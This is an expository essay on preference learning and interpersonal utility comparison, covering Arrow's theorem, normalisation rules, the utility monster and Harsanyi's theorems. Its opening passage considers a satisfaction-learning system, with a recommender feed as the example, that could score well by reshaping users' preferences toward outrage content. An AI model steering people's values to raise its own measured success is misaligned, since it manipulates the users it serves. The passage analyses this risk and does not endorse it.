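All these methods try to recover what a person already wants or values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences form partly through interaction, including with the systems that try to learn them. They cite research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Even the way a question is asked can change the answer, since people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate.

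A system that learns from people's satisfaction could succeed by changing what satisfies them. Suppose Owen values an hour of science videos at 6 and an hour of angry political clips at 2. After a month of science videos he would value them at 7, and after a month of angry clips he would value those at 9. The science feed is better by his original preferences, 6 to 2, but the angry feed is better by the preferences he would have at the end of each month, 9 to 7.

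Using the original preferences would stop the system from benefiting by changing them, but it would also count against ordinary learning. A student who starts out bored by chemistry and comes to love it has changed for the better, and teachers try to bring about such changes. Alternatively, a change could count only if the person would endorse it on reflection. Owen might welcome a growing taste for science and reject a taste for outrage. But reflection can also be influenced, and the girl who never went to school might reject a change that would benefit her.

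Kanwal and Tran propose that developers try to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation, and to leave people with more power over their own lives. These are reasonable aims, but a developer who pursued them would have to decide what counts as manipulation and which changes to prevent. Those decisions could give the developer more influence over people's values than it would have if it only tried to satisfy their existing preferences.

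The evidence that recommender systems change people's attitudes is mixed. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets. They cite a large 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms did not significantly affect hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. That experiment could not detect slower effects that work through what people choose to post. A chatbot that talks with someone every day might influence them more than a feed does, or differently.

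Even if we knew exactly how each feed would change Owen, we would need a common scale for his two possible future selves to compare the 9 with the 7, just as we need one to compare Ann's gains with Ben's.

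## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

People compare each other's gains and losses every day, usually without difficulty. In *Two platitudes about interpersonal comparisons*, Rossi (2006) takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Two children, Adam and Eve, have to share one can of soup, either clam chowder or tomato. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve slightly prefers the tomato soup. They agree on the chowder because both believe Adam cares more.

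Suppose the children could also have plain bread, and an observer assigns numbers to their preferences. The last two rows show what happens if the observer multiplies Eve's numbers by 10.

| | Chowder | Tomato soup | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Eve | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Eve, multiplied by 10 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| New total | 50 | 60 | 4 |

No choice Eve makes could distinguish the two sets of numbers. Under both, for example, she is indifferent between chowder and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of tomato soup and a one-third chance of bread, because 4/6 equals 40/60. But with the second set, tomato soup has the highest total instead of chowder, just as multiplying Ben's scores by 10 changed which chatbot reply had the highest total.

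Any multiplier above 5 would have this effect, because having chowder instead of tomato soup raises Adam's utility by 10 and lowers Eve's by 2. The children therefore don't need an exact exchange rate between their units. Their agreement is right, as a judgement about the total, if one of Eve's units is worth less than five of Adam's, though it is hard to say what evidence could show even that.

### Levels, gains and a shared zero

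List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes three kinds of comparison. Writing uᵢ(x) for person i's utility in situation x, they are:

- Levels: uᵢ(x) ≥ uⱼ(y). For example, Adam with chowder is at least as well off as Eve with bread.
- Gains and losses: (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) / (uⱼ(z) − uⱼ(w)) = λ, for some number λ. For example, Adam gains five times as much from a change as Eve loses.
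- A shared zero: whether uᵢ(x) is positive, zero or negative, where zero means the same for everyone, such as the line between pleasure and pain.

A statement of the last kind mentions only one person, but it still allows comparisons, because anyone above the line is better off than anyone below it.

Different aims require different comparisons between people. Maximizing total utility requires comparing people's gains and losses but not their levels, since adding 100 to all of one person's utilities raises every option's total by 100 and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Helping whoever is worst off requires comparing levels. Minimizing the number of people in pain requires a shared zero point, below which a person counts as being in pain.

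A body of information supports a comparison if the comparison is invariant, meaning that it stays true however we change the utility numbers within the limits the information sets. If we know only the children's choices between lotteries, we can multiply Eve's numbers by 10 and leave Adam's alone, so the claim that Adam gains five times as much as Eve loses is not invariant. It would be invariant if we had a reason to apply the same multiplier to both children.

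### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a group needs such comparisons if it wants a reasonable rule for ranking its options. The rule takes in everyone's utilities and produces a single complete and transitive ranking. Arrow wanted it to meet four conditions:

- It works whatever utilities people have.
- If everyone gets more utility from one option than from another, the rule ranks that option higher.
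- The ranking of any two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- There is no dictator, whose preference between two options always prevails.

If there are at least three options and the utilities record only how each person ranks them, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails, for example, when Ann ranks A above B above C, Ben ranks B above C above A, and Clara ranks C above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

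The table combines List's results on which comparisons are invariant with results on when a rule can meet Arrow's conditions.

| What the numbers record | Changes allowed | Levels | Gains | Zero | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | A different increasing function for each person | No | No | No | No |
| Order and a shared zero | The same, if signs stay the same | No | No | Yes | Yes |
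| Each person's cardinal utility | A different multiplier and constant for each person | No | No | No | No |
| Cardinal utility and a shared zero | A different multiplier for each person | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order and shared levels | One increasing function for everyone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cardinal utility and a shared unit | One multiplier for everyone, a different constant for each person | No | Yes | No | Yes |
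| Cardinal utility with shared levels and unit | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All of these | One multiplier for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule exists exactly when at least one kind of comparison between people is invariant. If gains are comparable, the group can add up utilities. If levels are comparable, it can rank options by the utility of the worst-off person.

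Cardinal utility alone doesn't help. Measuring Eve's loss against the gap between her best and worst lunches, and Adam's against his, would make the choice between the two soups depend on bread, which would violate Arrow's third condition.

### The sceptical argument

Many economists have concluded that nobody can make these comparisons. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. People's choices, even between lotteries, do not determine how one person's utility compares with another's.
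2. No other observation determines it either.
3. If no observation can determine a comparison, it is meaningless or impossible.

List quotes three classic statements of this scepticism. William Stanley Jevons wrote in the nineteenth century that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that we could never discover the difference if it felt everything more strongly in the same proportion. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that we can each introspect only on our own mind, so we have no way to compare two people's satisfactions. Arrow wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparisons of utility have "no meaning".

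If Jevons is right that one mind might feel a thousand times more than another, there is a fact about how their feelings compare, even though we can't discover it. Arrow's statement implies that there is no such fact.

List therefore separates three conclusions. A comparison is underdetermined if the evidence fits both it and a rival comparison. It is indeterminate if, in addition, no fact makes either one correct. It is impossible only if there is no basis at all for making it. List accepts that comparisons are underdetermined and may be indeterminate, but denies that this makes them impossible.

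List likens comparing people's utilities to translating a language. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". With suitable adjustments elsewhere in the dictionary, both translations fit everything the speakers say and do. Quine thought that no fact settles which is right, yet people translate successfully because they have conventions for choosing among the dictionaries that fit.

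The analogy shows that the third premise doesn't follow from the other two. That premise is also so strict that it would rule out preference orders. But translators who share conventions seldom have much at stake in choosing between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", while two people competing for the same money or medical care may each have a reason to reject the other's convention.

### Inferring feelings from reactions

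Sceptics can defend the second premise only if people's faces, words and brain activity don't show how their utilities compare. The economist Ian Little thought they often do. If we accept a man's behaviour as evidence that he has a mind, he argued, we should also accept it as evidence of whether he is happy or miserable. And when we call someone habitually miserable, we must be comparing him with other people, since he can't be habitually more miserable than he usually is.

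List examines how much an unlimited supply of such evidence could establish. Suppose we could measure some reaction, such as a facial expression or brain activity, on the same scale for everyone, and it always rose with the person's utility. Adam grimaces at tomato soup, and Eve shrugs at chowder. Adam may dislike the soup more than Eve dislikes the chowder, or they may feel the same and Adam may show his feelings more. We can multiply Eve's utilities by 10 and still fit the evidence if we also suppose that she shows a tenth as much reaction for each unit of utility.

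To exclude that possibility, we have to assume that everyone converts utility into the reaction in the same way. We can then compare people's utility levels if we observe a reaction to each option, and their gains in utility if we observe a reaction to each change. Response times could also let us compare gains if people with equal preferences always chose equally fast. We can't test the assumption that everyone converts utility in the same way without an independent measure of what each person feels.

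John Harsanyi, who also argued for utilitarianism using the idea of an impartial observer, defended the assumption as good scientific method. He wrote in 1955 that if two people behave alike in every relevant way we can observe, we have no reason to assume a hidden difference between them. Similarly, physicists don't assume undetectable differences between electrons that behave identically.

Rossi is not convinced, because Adam's choices depend on how strongly he prefers chowder to his other options, and Eve's depend on how strongly she prefers tomato soup to hers. Whether his preference is stronger than hers does not affect what either of them does. A theory with a common scale therefore explains no more of their behaviour than a theory without one. Rossi adds that a common scale does not make the theory simpler either, and that even if it did, simplicity might be only a convenience and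 no guide to the truth.

This objection seems partly right. Harsanyi's principle counts against someone who claims that Eve secretly feels ten times as much as she shows, because one law relating feeling to expression is simpler than a separate law for each child. But the principle doesn't count against someone who declines to compare the two children, because that person hasn't assumed a hidden difference. And even if we accept the principle, it applies most clearly to people who behave alike, while most disputes involve people who don't.

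Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, argues that the brain can provide the missing connection. If each type of brain state corresponds to one type of attitude towards one's life, two people in the same type of brain state must have the same type of attitude. A brain state would be better evidence than a grimace because people can't easily exaggerate it. The comparison would still rest on an assumption about how brain states and attitudes are related, and Sevilla leaves open whether a person has any single attitude whose strength measures their overall well-being.

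In a later thesis, Rossi (2009) offers a different defence of comparisons, based on a "modest" transcendental argument. Rossi rejects arguments that similarity is the best explanation of behaviour or that people are born assuming it. A transcendental argument identifies what we must believe in order to do something we already do. According to Gandjour (2024), to interpret other people's behaviour we must believe that they would form the same preferences as us in the same circumstances. Rossi's argument relies on the view that beliefs can be justified by fitting together with one another, and it shows at most that we are entitled to this belief, not that it is true.

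Gandjour objects that this reasoning is not enough to compare people in different circumstances. We might learn from it that Adam values chowder two and a half times as much as bread, and compare that ratio with one of Eve's. But neither ratio shows whether his gain makes up for her loss.

### Agreement and justified belief

Adam and Eve agreed about whose preference was stronger, as couples who know each other well often do. But *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility* (Narens and Luce, 1983) shows that people could agree completely without having discovered a fact about whose is stronger.

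Suppose Nadia wants to go to the cinema and Tom wants to watch football. Her outing is worth 6 on her scale and his match is worth 4 on his. If each uses the other's numbers unchanged, both conclude that the cinema matters more. But if Nadia doubles Tom's numbers and Tom halves hers, she compares her 6 with 8, he compares her 3 with his 4, and both conclude that the football matters more. In general, for any increasing function g, if Nadia applies g to Tom's utilities and Tom applies the inverse of g to hers, they will agree about every pair of outings.

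If Nadia and Tom also agree about which pairs of outings are best for the two of them together, and both judge this by adding utilities, g must be a straight line, but its slope could still be 1, 2 or 50. Narens and Luce think the comparisons a couple settles on probably depend on accidents of how they reached agreement, such as who first proposed a ranking that the other accepted.

Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, answers that sceptics ask for too much, because we need only justified beliefs about who gains more, and such beliefs can be wrong. Suppose ten students each secretly cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string. Seven say their red piece is longer, and three say their blue piece is. If we know nothing else, we have more reason to believe that the red pieces are longer in total than that the blue ones are. One student may have cut a very long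 blue piece, but we have no evidence of that, and assuming it would be biased.

The string example is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty makes comparison impossible, but a weaker answer to Arrow. String has a length whether or not we can see it, while the question here is whether utilities have comparable sizes at all. Coakley suggests that the overall good may just be what we get by combining information about individuals in an unbiased and coherent way. On that view, we don't need to assume that each person has an absolute amount of welfare. But if the requirement to be unbiased comes from morality, as Coakley allows, comparisons rest partly on a moral judgement.

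### Conventions and value judgements

Robbins would have accepted that conclusion. He thought only that economists could not present comparisons of people's gains and losses as scientific findings, though his critics often read him as saying that nobody should make such comparisons. Colander's *What Was “It” that Robbins Was Defining?* explains that Robbins wanted value judgements kept out of economic science but thought applied policy had to include them. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 response to the economist Roy Harrod, Robbins said that their disagreement had very slender practical implications. He described his attitude to political questions as "provisional utilitarianism" and, in a passage that Mises Wire quotes, called most political calculations that don't treat people as if they were equal "morally revolting".

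Robbins took a similar view of economic statistics. In a preface to his 1932 essay, he wrote that adding up a national income depends on assumptions that are "essentially conventional", and that economists may still do it if they keep this in mind. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) describes a group of other economists who also thought comparisons were normative but accepted them as a basis for policy.

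List shows how a convention of this kind can produce definite comparisons. We pick two situations, such as severe deprivation and having everything one needs, and stipulate that each gives everyone the same utility. If we also know how people choose between lotteries, this fixes the unit and the zero of each person's scale. For example, Sam's utility is the square root of Sam's income, and Clara's is the logarithm of hers. The table shows the result of two stipulations.

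| Situations assumed to be equal for both | Gain from £10,000 to £40,000 | Gain from £40,000 to £90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 is 0 and £90,000 is 1 | Sam 0.50, Clara 0.63 | Sam 0.50, Clara 0.37 |
| £10,000 is 0 and £40,000 is 1 | Sam 1, Clara 1 | Sam 1, Clara 0.58 |

Under the first stipulation, if only one of them can have a rise from £10,000 to £40,000, it should go to Clara. Under the second, it makes no difference who gets it. Both stipulations imply that a rise from £40,000 to £90,000 is worth more to Sam than to Clara.

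List calls this way of settling comparisons non-arbitrary because we can give moral reasons for choosing particular situations. We can also vary the situations from person to person, since someone with a disability may need more money to escape deprivation. The reasons have to be good, though, because Sam's and Clara's choices cannot show that either stipulation is wrong. Robbins's wish to treat people as equals doesn't help us choose between the stipulations, since both treat Sam and Clara equally in some respect.

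### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that the zero-one rule follows from the preference-satisfaction account of welfare and is not just a convention. The rule assigns 1 to the top of each person's ranking and 0 to the bottom, and uses choices between lotteries to place everything in between. If welfare is preference satisfaction, two people at the top of their rankings must be equally well off, because their preferences are completely satisfied. Two people at the bottom must also be equally well off, because their preferences are not satisfied at all.

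Economists usually defend the rule as fair, but Hausman's argument doesn't appeal to fairness. He thinks that anyone who claims Ann's best option gives her more than Ben's best option gives him must be treating utility as a feeling or some other good, not as the satisfaction of preferences. Rossi objects to 0-to-1 scales because one person might prefer their best option ten times as strongly as another person prefers theirs. But Rossi means the strength of a preference and Hausman means how fully the world satisfies it, so both could be right.

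The rule applies only in limited conditions. Hausman says that if people's preferences only rank options, we can identify the top and the bottom but cannot compare positions in between. Counting the options above and below each position doesn't help, because there is no single correct way to count options. The count would also be morally irrelevant, since it would depend on how many things a person happened to imagine. Even with cardinal utility, the rule needs a best and a worst point, so it fails for someone who can always imagine something better and therefore has no top to set to 1.

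Hausman doesn't recommend the rule for deciding whom to help. The top and bottom are the best and worst things a person has conceived of, so someone who can imagine great bliss counts as worse off than someone with a modest imagination in the same circumstances. In Sevilla's example, two men each have the option they would choose over anything else, but one is depressed and the other is happy. The rule counts them as equally well off.

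Hausman concludes that we should stop identifying welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. He argues that preference satisfaction permits only the zero-one rule, that this rule gives ethically unacceptable comparisons, and that an account of welfare must permit acceptable ones. Weintraub (1996) rejects his arguments that preference satisfaction permits only this rule, and thinks that his last claim, if true, would also undermine other plausible accounts of the good. The depressed man is a strong objection to the zero-one rule even if Weintraub is right. But someone who thinks preference satisfaction permits other rules can reject the zero-one rule and keep the account of welfare.

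### When normalisations conflict

A normalisation puts different people's utilities on a common scale by making some feature of them equal. The zero-one rule equalises the range, the gap between a person's highest and lowest utility. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare it with alternatives in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly ask how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh one theory against another, but that problem has the same mathematical form as comparing people's utilities.

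One alternative is to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. Suppose Ann and her neighbour Bob have these utilities for four plans:

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total with equal variances | 3.27 | 2 | 2.29 | 2.54 |

Ann's and Bob's utilities both already have a range of 1, so under the equal-range method we add them as they are, and x beats y. Their variances differ, at 0.25 for Ann and 0.155 for Bob. To equalise the variances, we divide each person's utilities by the square root of their variance, which is 0.5 for Ann and about 0.39 for Bob. Now y beats x. Plan w comes first under both methods, so the conflict matters only if w is unavailable.

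Amartya Sen suggested one alternative in 1970 to show that the zero-one rule was not the only even-handed method. It gives everyone's worst option 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1, which has the same effect as equalising the gap between each person's mean and minimum utility. The table shows Bob's loss from having x instead of y as a multiple of Ann's gain.

| What the rule makes equal | Bob's loss, if Ann's gain is 1 | Higher total |
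|---|---|---|
| Gap between mean and lowest | 0.75 | x |
| Range | 0.90 | x |
| Average gap between two options | 1.06 | y |
| Gap between highest and mean | 1.13 | y |
| Variance | 1.14 | y |
| Average distance from the median | 1.29 | y |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge such rules by whether they give everyone an "equal say". Rules based on the distance from the mean to only the highest or only the lowest utility fail this test because they treat mirror-image preferences differently. Someone with utilities of 0.5, 1, 0.1 and 0 ranks the options in the opposite order from Bob, but the gaps between their utilities are the same sizes as his. Equalising the gap between each person's highest and mean utility would still give Bob's gaps 1.5 times as much weight as the other person's.

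Equal ranges favour people like Ann, who sort everything into good and bad with nothing in between. In any choice between a good option and a bad one, Ann's whole range is at stake. Someone who can imagine one wonderful outcome and one terrible one, and finds everything else about equally good, has little at stake in most decisions. Equal variances reduce this imbalance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that reasonable axioms support equal variances under both of their formal versions of equal say, and they tentatively prefer that rule. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by someone who worked with them, describes the search for a principled normalisation as in a sense a failure.

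The results of all these rules depend on which options we include. If we remove w and recalculate the variances, Bob's loss falls from 1.14 to 0.94, and x beats y again. If we list only x and y, every rule produces a tie, because each person has one better option and one worse one. Normalising over two options at a time is the same as taking a vote, and the votes of Ann, Ben and Clara over A, B and C formed a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to normalise once, over all the options a person might ever face, weighted by how likely each is to arise. This avoids cycles, but an observer would have to know how x and y compare with everything else Ann and Bob might ever choose between.

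People can also gain by lying about their utilities. Suppose only x and y are available but the rule uses reported utilities for all four plans. If Ann claims that w is worth 0 to her, her variance falls, her preference for x gets more weight, and x narrowly beats y. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation is immune to such lying if it respects unanimous preferences and makes nobody a dictator.

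Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes of normalising utilities. It can be used to find out how people's utilities compare, to give people a fair influence even if their utilities differ in size, or to reach a decision when there is no fact about how they compare. Giving everyone's utilities equal variance seems reasonable for the last two purposes. For the first, we would need evidence that people's utilities really do vary equally, and none of the axioms provides that. Whitfill and Slocum equalised variances when they rescaled their labellers' sums of money, so the same limit applies to their scores.

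### The utility monster

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains far more utility from anything it receives than other people lose by giving it up, so maximising total utility would mean giving the monster nearly everything.

Jevons's argument implies that anyone might be a utility monster. If Bob felt everything a thousand times as strongly as the table shows, he would make exactly the same choices, but y would be worth 900 to him, while x is worth 1 to Ann. Under Harsanyi's principle, we should not believe this if Bob also looks and behaves like everyone else. Coakley agrees and adds that a person who might secretly feel much more might equally well feel much less.

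If we compare people's utility by their reactions, we could recognise a utility monster by its extreme reactions. But we might also mistake an expressive person for one, and anyone who would benefit from exaggerating has a reason to do so.

On Hausman's account, monsters of this kind cannot exist. If utility only ranks options, gains have no size, so it makes no sense to say that Bob always gains more. If his utility is cardinal and has a maximum and a minimum, the zero-one rule and every other rule in the table divide his numbers by 1,000, which restores the original ones.

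That protects Ann from having to give Bob everything, but it also removes differences we might want to keep. Suppose one patient's condition ranges from comfort to agony, and another's from comfort to a mild itch. If those are the best and worst states each patient can conceive of, the zero-one rule makes curing the itch as important as ending the agony. Treating the two ranges as equal may be acceptable if the patients are voting on where to hold a meeting, but not if a hospital can treat only one of them.

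Equalizing variances also allows a different kind of utility monster. Suppose Dora assigns a utility of 1 to one option in a hundred and 0 to the rest, while other people each assign 1 to half of the options and 0 to the other half. Dora's utilities vary less than theirs, so equalizing the variances magnifies her one preference. In a decision about the option she wants, her preference would carry as much weight as those of about five other people. If ranges were equalized instead, her preference would count the same as each of theirs.

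## Harsanyi's theorems: is a sum of utilities a sum of welfare?

Normalising people's utilities lets us add them up, but it doesn't show that the option with the highest total is best. Utilitarians believe it is, provided the total is a total of welfare. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism at length but assumed without argument that welfare should be added up. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) tried to argue for this assumption, using the same theory of lotteries that gives each person a von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility.

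### The Aggregation Theorem

The Aggregation Theorem concerns a fixed group of people. Each of them ranks lotteries, and an overall ranking puts the same lotteries in order from better to worse for the group as a whole. Harsanyi assumed that:

- each person's ranking satisfies the VNM axioms, so it follows expected utility;
- the overall ranking satisfies them too;
- the overall ranking respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the overall ranking, and if somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first ranks higher.

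It follows that the overall value of any lottery is

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + c,

where uᵢ is person i's expected VNM utility, each weight aᵢ is a positive number, and c is a constant that affects no comparison.

An example with two people shows why. Ann and Ben have applied for a training course, and each cares only about their own place. Each has a utility of 1 for a full place and 0 for none. Let the overall value be 0 if neither gets a place, a if only Ann does, and b if only Ben does.

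| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No places | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full place for Ann only | 1 | 0 | a |
| Full place for Ben only | 0 | 1 | b |
| Part-time places for both | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6a + 0.3b |
| Full places for both | 1 | 1 | a + b |

The last two overall values follow from the assumptions. Ann is indifferent between a part-time place and a 60% chance of a full one, and Ben between a part-time place and a 30% chance of a full one. Consider a lottery that gives a full place to Ann with probability 60%, to Ben with probability 30%, and to nobody otherwise. Both are indifferent between this lottery and the part-time places, so the two options must tie in the overall ranking. The overall ranking follows expected utility, so the lottery is worth 0.6a + 0.3b, and so are the part-time places.

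The last row follows from comparing two coin tosses. The first decides whether Ann or Ben gets the only place, and the second decides whether both get places or neither does. Each person has an even chance of a place either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the tosses have equal overall value. The first is worth half of a + b and the second is worth half the value of full places for both, so full places for both must be worth a + b.

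*Harsanyi's trick* contrasts Harsanyi's result with Gérard Debreu's theorem, which also leads to a sum but assumes separability. Applied to people, separability means that the ranking of two outcomes never depends on how well off the unaffected people are. Harsanyi derived this property from expected utility and unanimity.

### The weights remain open

Ann's and Ben's choices don't determine the weights a and b. If both weights are 1, giving the only place to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben. If a is 1 and b is 3, giving it to Ben is better. Both overall rankings satisfy every assumption, and Ann and Ben make the same choices in either case.

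The weights also depend on the scale. Suppose the ranking with weights of 1 and 3 is correct, and an observer multiplies Ben's utilities by 3. Because

1 × u(Ann) + 3 × u(Ben) = 1 × u(Ann) + 1 × (3u(Ben)),

the same ranking now has equal weights. An observer can always choose scales that make the weights equal, so equal weights don't show that Ann and Ben count equally unless something besides their choices has already fixed the scales. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter that first appeared in 1991, describes the conclusions of Harsanyi's theorems as "weighted utilitarian" rules for this reason.

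If we had the overall ranking, we could usually work out the weights from it. Someone who thinks a guaranteed place for Ann is as good as a one-in-three chance of a place for Ben must give Ben three times Ann's weight on the original scales. This is a standard gamble across two people, but the answer is a third person's moral judgement.

Even the overall ranking doesn't determine the weights if people's preferences overlap too much. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives an example of this kind. Suppose Zoe's utility always equals Ann's plus Ben's. Then weights of 1 for all three produce the same ranking as weights of 3 for Ann, 3 for Ben and −1 for Zoe. Under the second set of weights, Zoe's liking an option seems to count against it, although the ranking respects unanimity.

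The philosopher John Broome accepts that ethical judgements help to determine how much good each person gets. On his view, quantities of people's good get their meaning in such a way that they add up to the general good. Jake Nebel, who quotes this view in an online discussion, disagrees and tends to think that we can compare people's good independently of such judgements. If Broome is right, we can't use the total of Ann's and Ben's gains to find out who should get the place, because comparing their gains already requires a judgement about who should get it.

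### The Impartial Observer

Harsanyi also argued for adding utilities by imagining an impartial observer who must choose for a group without knowing which member they will be. The observer has an equal chance of being anyone in the group, and therefore ranks lotteries over positions such as being Ann when Ann gets the place, or being Ben when Ann gets it.

Harsanyi assumed that the observer and all the members follow expected utility theory. He also assumed that an observer who is certain to be Ann ranks lotteries exactly as Ann does, which he called the principle of acceptance. Under these assumptions, the observer ranks options by the average of everyone's utilities.

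An equal chance of being each person does not by itself guarantee equal weights, although *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's claim that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates". The principle of acceptance covers only comparisons within one person's life, so the observer must also decide how getting the place as Ann compares with getting it as Ben.

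Suppose one observer thinks a place is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and another thinks it is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben. The first values giving it to Ann at 0.5 and to Ben at 1.5, while the second reverses these values. Both satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. The argument therefore uses comparisons of people's gains without providing them. Like the rule of maximising total utility, it doesn't require comparisons of people's utility levels.

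Some philosophers also doubt that the observer should maximise an average. John Rawls thought that people who didn't know their own position would try to make the worst position as good as possible. If one policy gives two people utilities of 10 and 2 and another gives them 5 and 4, Harsanyi's observer would choose the first because its average is higher (6 against 4.5), while Rawls's would choose the second because its worst-off person gets 4 instead of 2.

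### The Sen-Weymark objection

Suppose we have reliable comparisons between people and accept all the assumptions. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argue that the theorems still don't support utilitarianism:

1. A VNM utility function represents how a person ranks lotteries.
2. The person's welfare may be a curved function of that utility, which puts outcomes in the same order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps.
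3. If it is, the option with the highest total VNM utility may not have the highest total welfare.
4. Therefore Harsanyi hasn't shown that the best option is the one with the most welfare.

Clara's VNM utility is the logarithm of her income. Suppose her colleague Lena has the same attitude to gambles, the overall ranking gives them equal weight, and each woman's welfare is the square root of her income.

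| Clara's and Lena's incomes | Total VNM utility | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 each | 10.60 + 10.60 = 21.19 | 200 + 200 = 400 |
| £10,000 and £100,000 | 9.21 + 11.51 = 20.72 | 100 + 316 = 416 |

Harsanyi's formula favours equal incomes, although unequal incomes produce more welfare. In terms of welfare w, each woman's VNM utility is 2 ln(w), so the formula gives more weight to a gain in welfare when the person is worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and many defend it as an alternative to utilitarianism. In this example, someone could accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions and still be a prioritarian.

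Weymark adds that even the use of a sum depends on the chosen format. Clara's and Lena's incomes can serve as their utilities if we rank gambles by the geometric mean. We would then get the same overall ranking by multiplying the two incomes instead of adding utilities. The product is 1.6 billion for the equal incomes and 1 billion for the unequal ones.

Harsanyi thought Sen was quarrelling about words. He replied that if we always choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of VNM utilities, we are acting as utilitarians, and refusing to call those utilities welfare is an elaborate "camouflage operation". But this doesn't answer the objection in Clara and Lena's case, because someone who cares about total welfare, as measured by the square root, will choose a different policy from the one with the highest weighted sum.

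### Was there a settled meaning to miss?

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether the second premise has a definite meaning. On her view, the meaning of "well-being" was as unsettled before decision theory as that of "twice as big" was for the movers with their packages. The square root was therefore not the true scale that Harsanyi failed to measure. He chose one of several permissible meanings of "well-being" and showed that, with this meaning, weighted utilitarianism follows from his assumptions.

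She finds the same thing in physics. Special relativity distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, and each fits only part of what Newton's followers said about "mass". Because their usage didn't determine which of the two they meant, a textbook that now defines "mass" as rest mass isn't wrong about what they meant.

Suppose Priya disagrees and says she simply knows that a rise from £10,000 to £40,000 does Clara as much good as a rise from £40,000 to £90,000, whatever gambles Clara accepts. Sen took a similar position, and a character in a conversation he imagined holds that such numbers reflect introspection.

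Greaves would ask what makes Priya's claim true. Priya might answer that welfare is happiness and that each rise takes Clara through the same number of just-distinguishable levels of happiness. This would give her claim a definite meaning that doesn't depend on gambles. But the number of levels may be a poor measure of how much a difference matters. There might be forty distinguishable levels between two kinds of comfort and only five between agony and moderate pain, yet few people would say that the first difference mattered eight times as much. Greaves argues that VNM utility avoids this problem because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking to get an outcome. If Priya has only her intuition to support her claim, Greaves doubts that it has enough content to be true or false.

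Fleurbaey and Mongin put a different kind of pressure on Priya. They grant her an independent measure of welfare and ask whether she can combine it with Harsanyi's assumptions. By her measure, these outcomes all have a total welfare of 400:

- £40,000 for each woman
- £10,000 for Clara and £90,000 for Lena
- £90,000 for Clara and £10,000 for Lena

Now suppose a coin toss decides between the two unequal outcomes. Each woman then has an even chance of £10,000 or £90,000, which she values the same as a certain £30,000. Both therefore prefer the equal incomes of £40,000, so under unanimity the equal incomes must rank above the toss. But Priya thinks either result of the toss is exactly as good as the equal incomes, so under expected utility the toss must rank level with them. Priya must give up her measure of total welfare, expected utility for the overall ranking, or unanimity about gambles.

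Fleurbaey and Mongin prove a general version. If someone ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and can extend that ranking to lotteries in line with Harsanyi's assumptions, each person's welfare must be one of their VNM utilities. The proof needs some technical conditions, such as enough diversity in people's preferences. They conclude that Harsanyi's argument was incomplete but not flawed. Greaves thinks the extra mathematics achieves nothing, because it assumes an independent measure of welfare, and she doubts that one exists.

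I would not expect Priya to surrender, though, and she has a principled way to resist.

On her measure, the toss gives each woman an average welfare of 200, the same as receiving £40,000 for certain, so she can say that their caution leads them to undervalue the gamble. She would then treat part of their attitude to risk as a mistake, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

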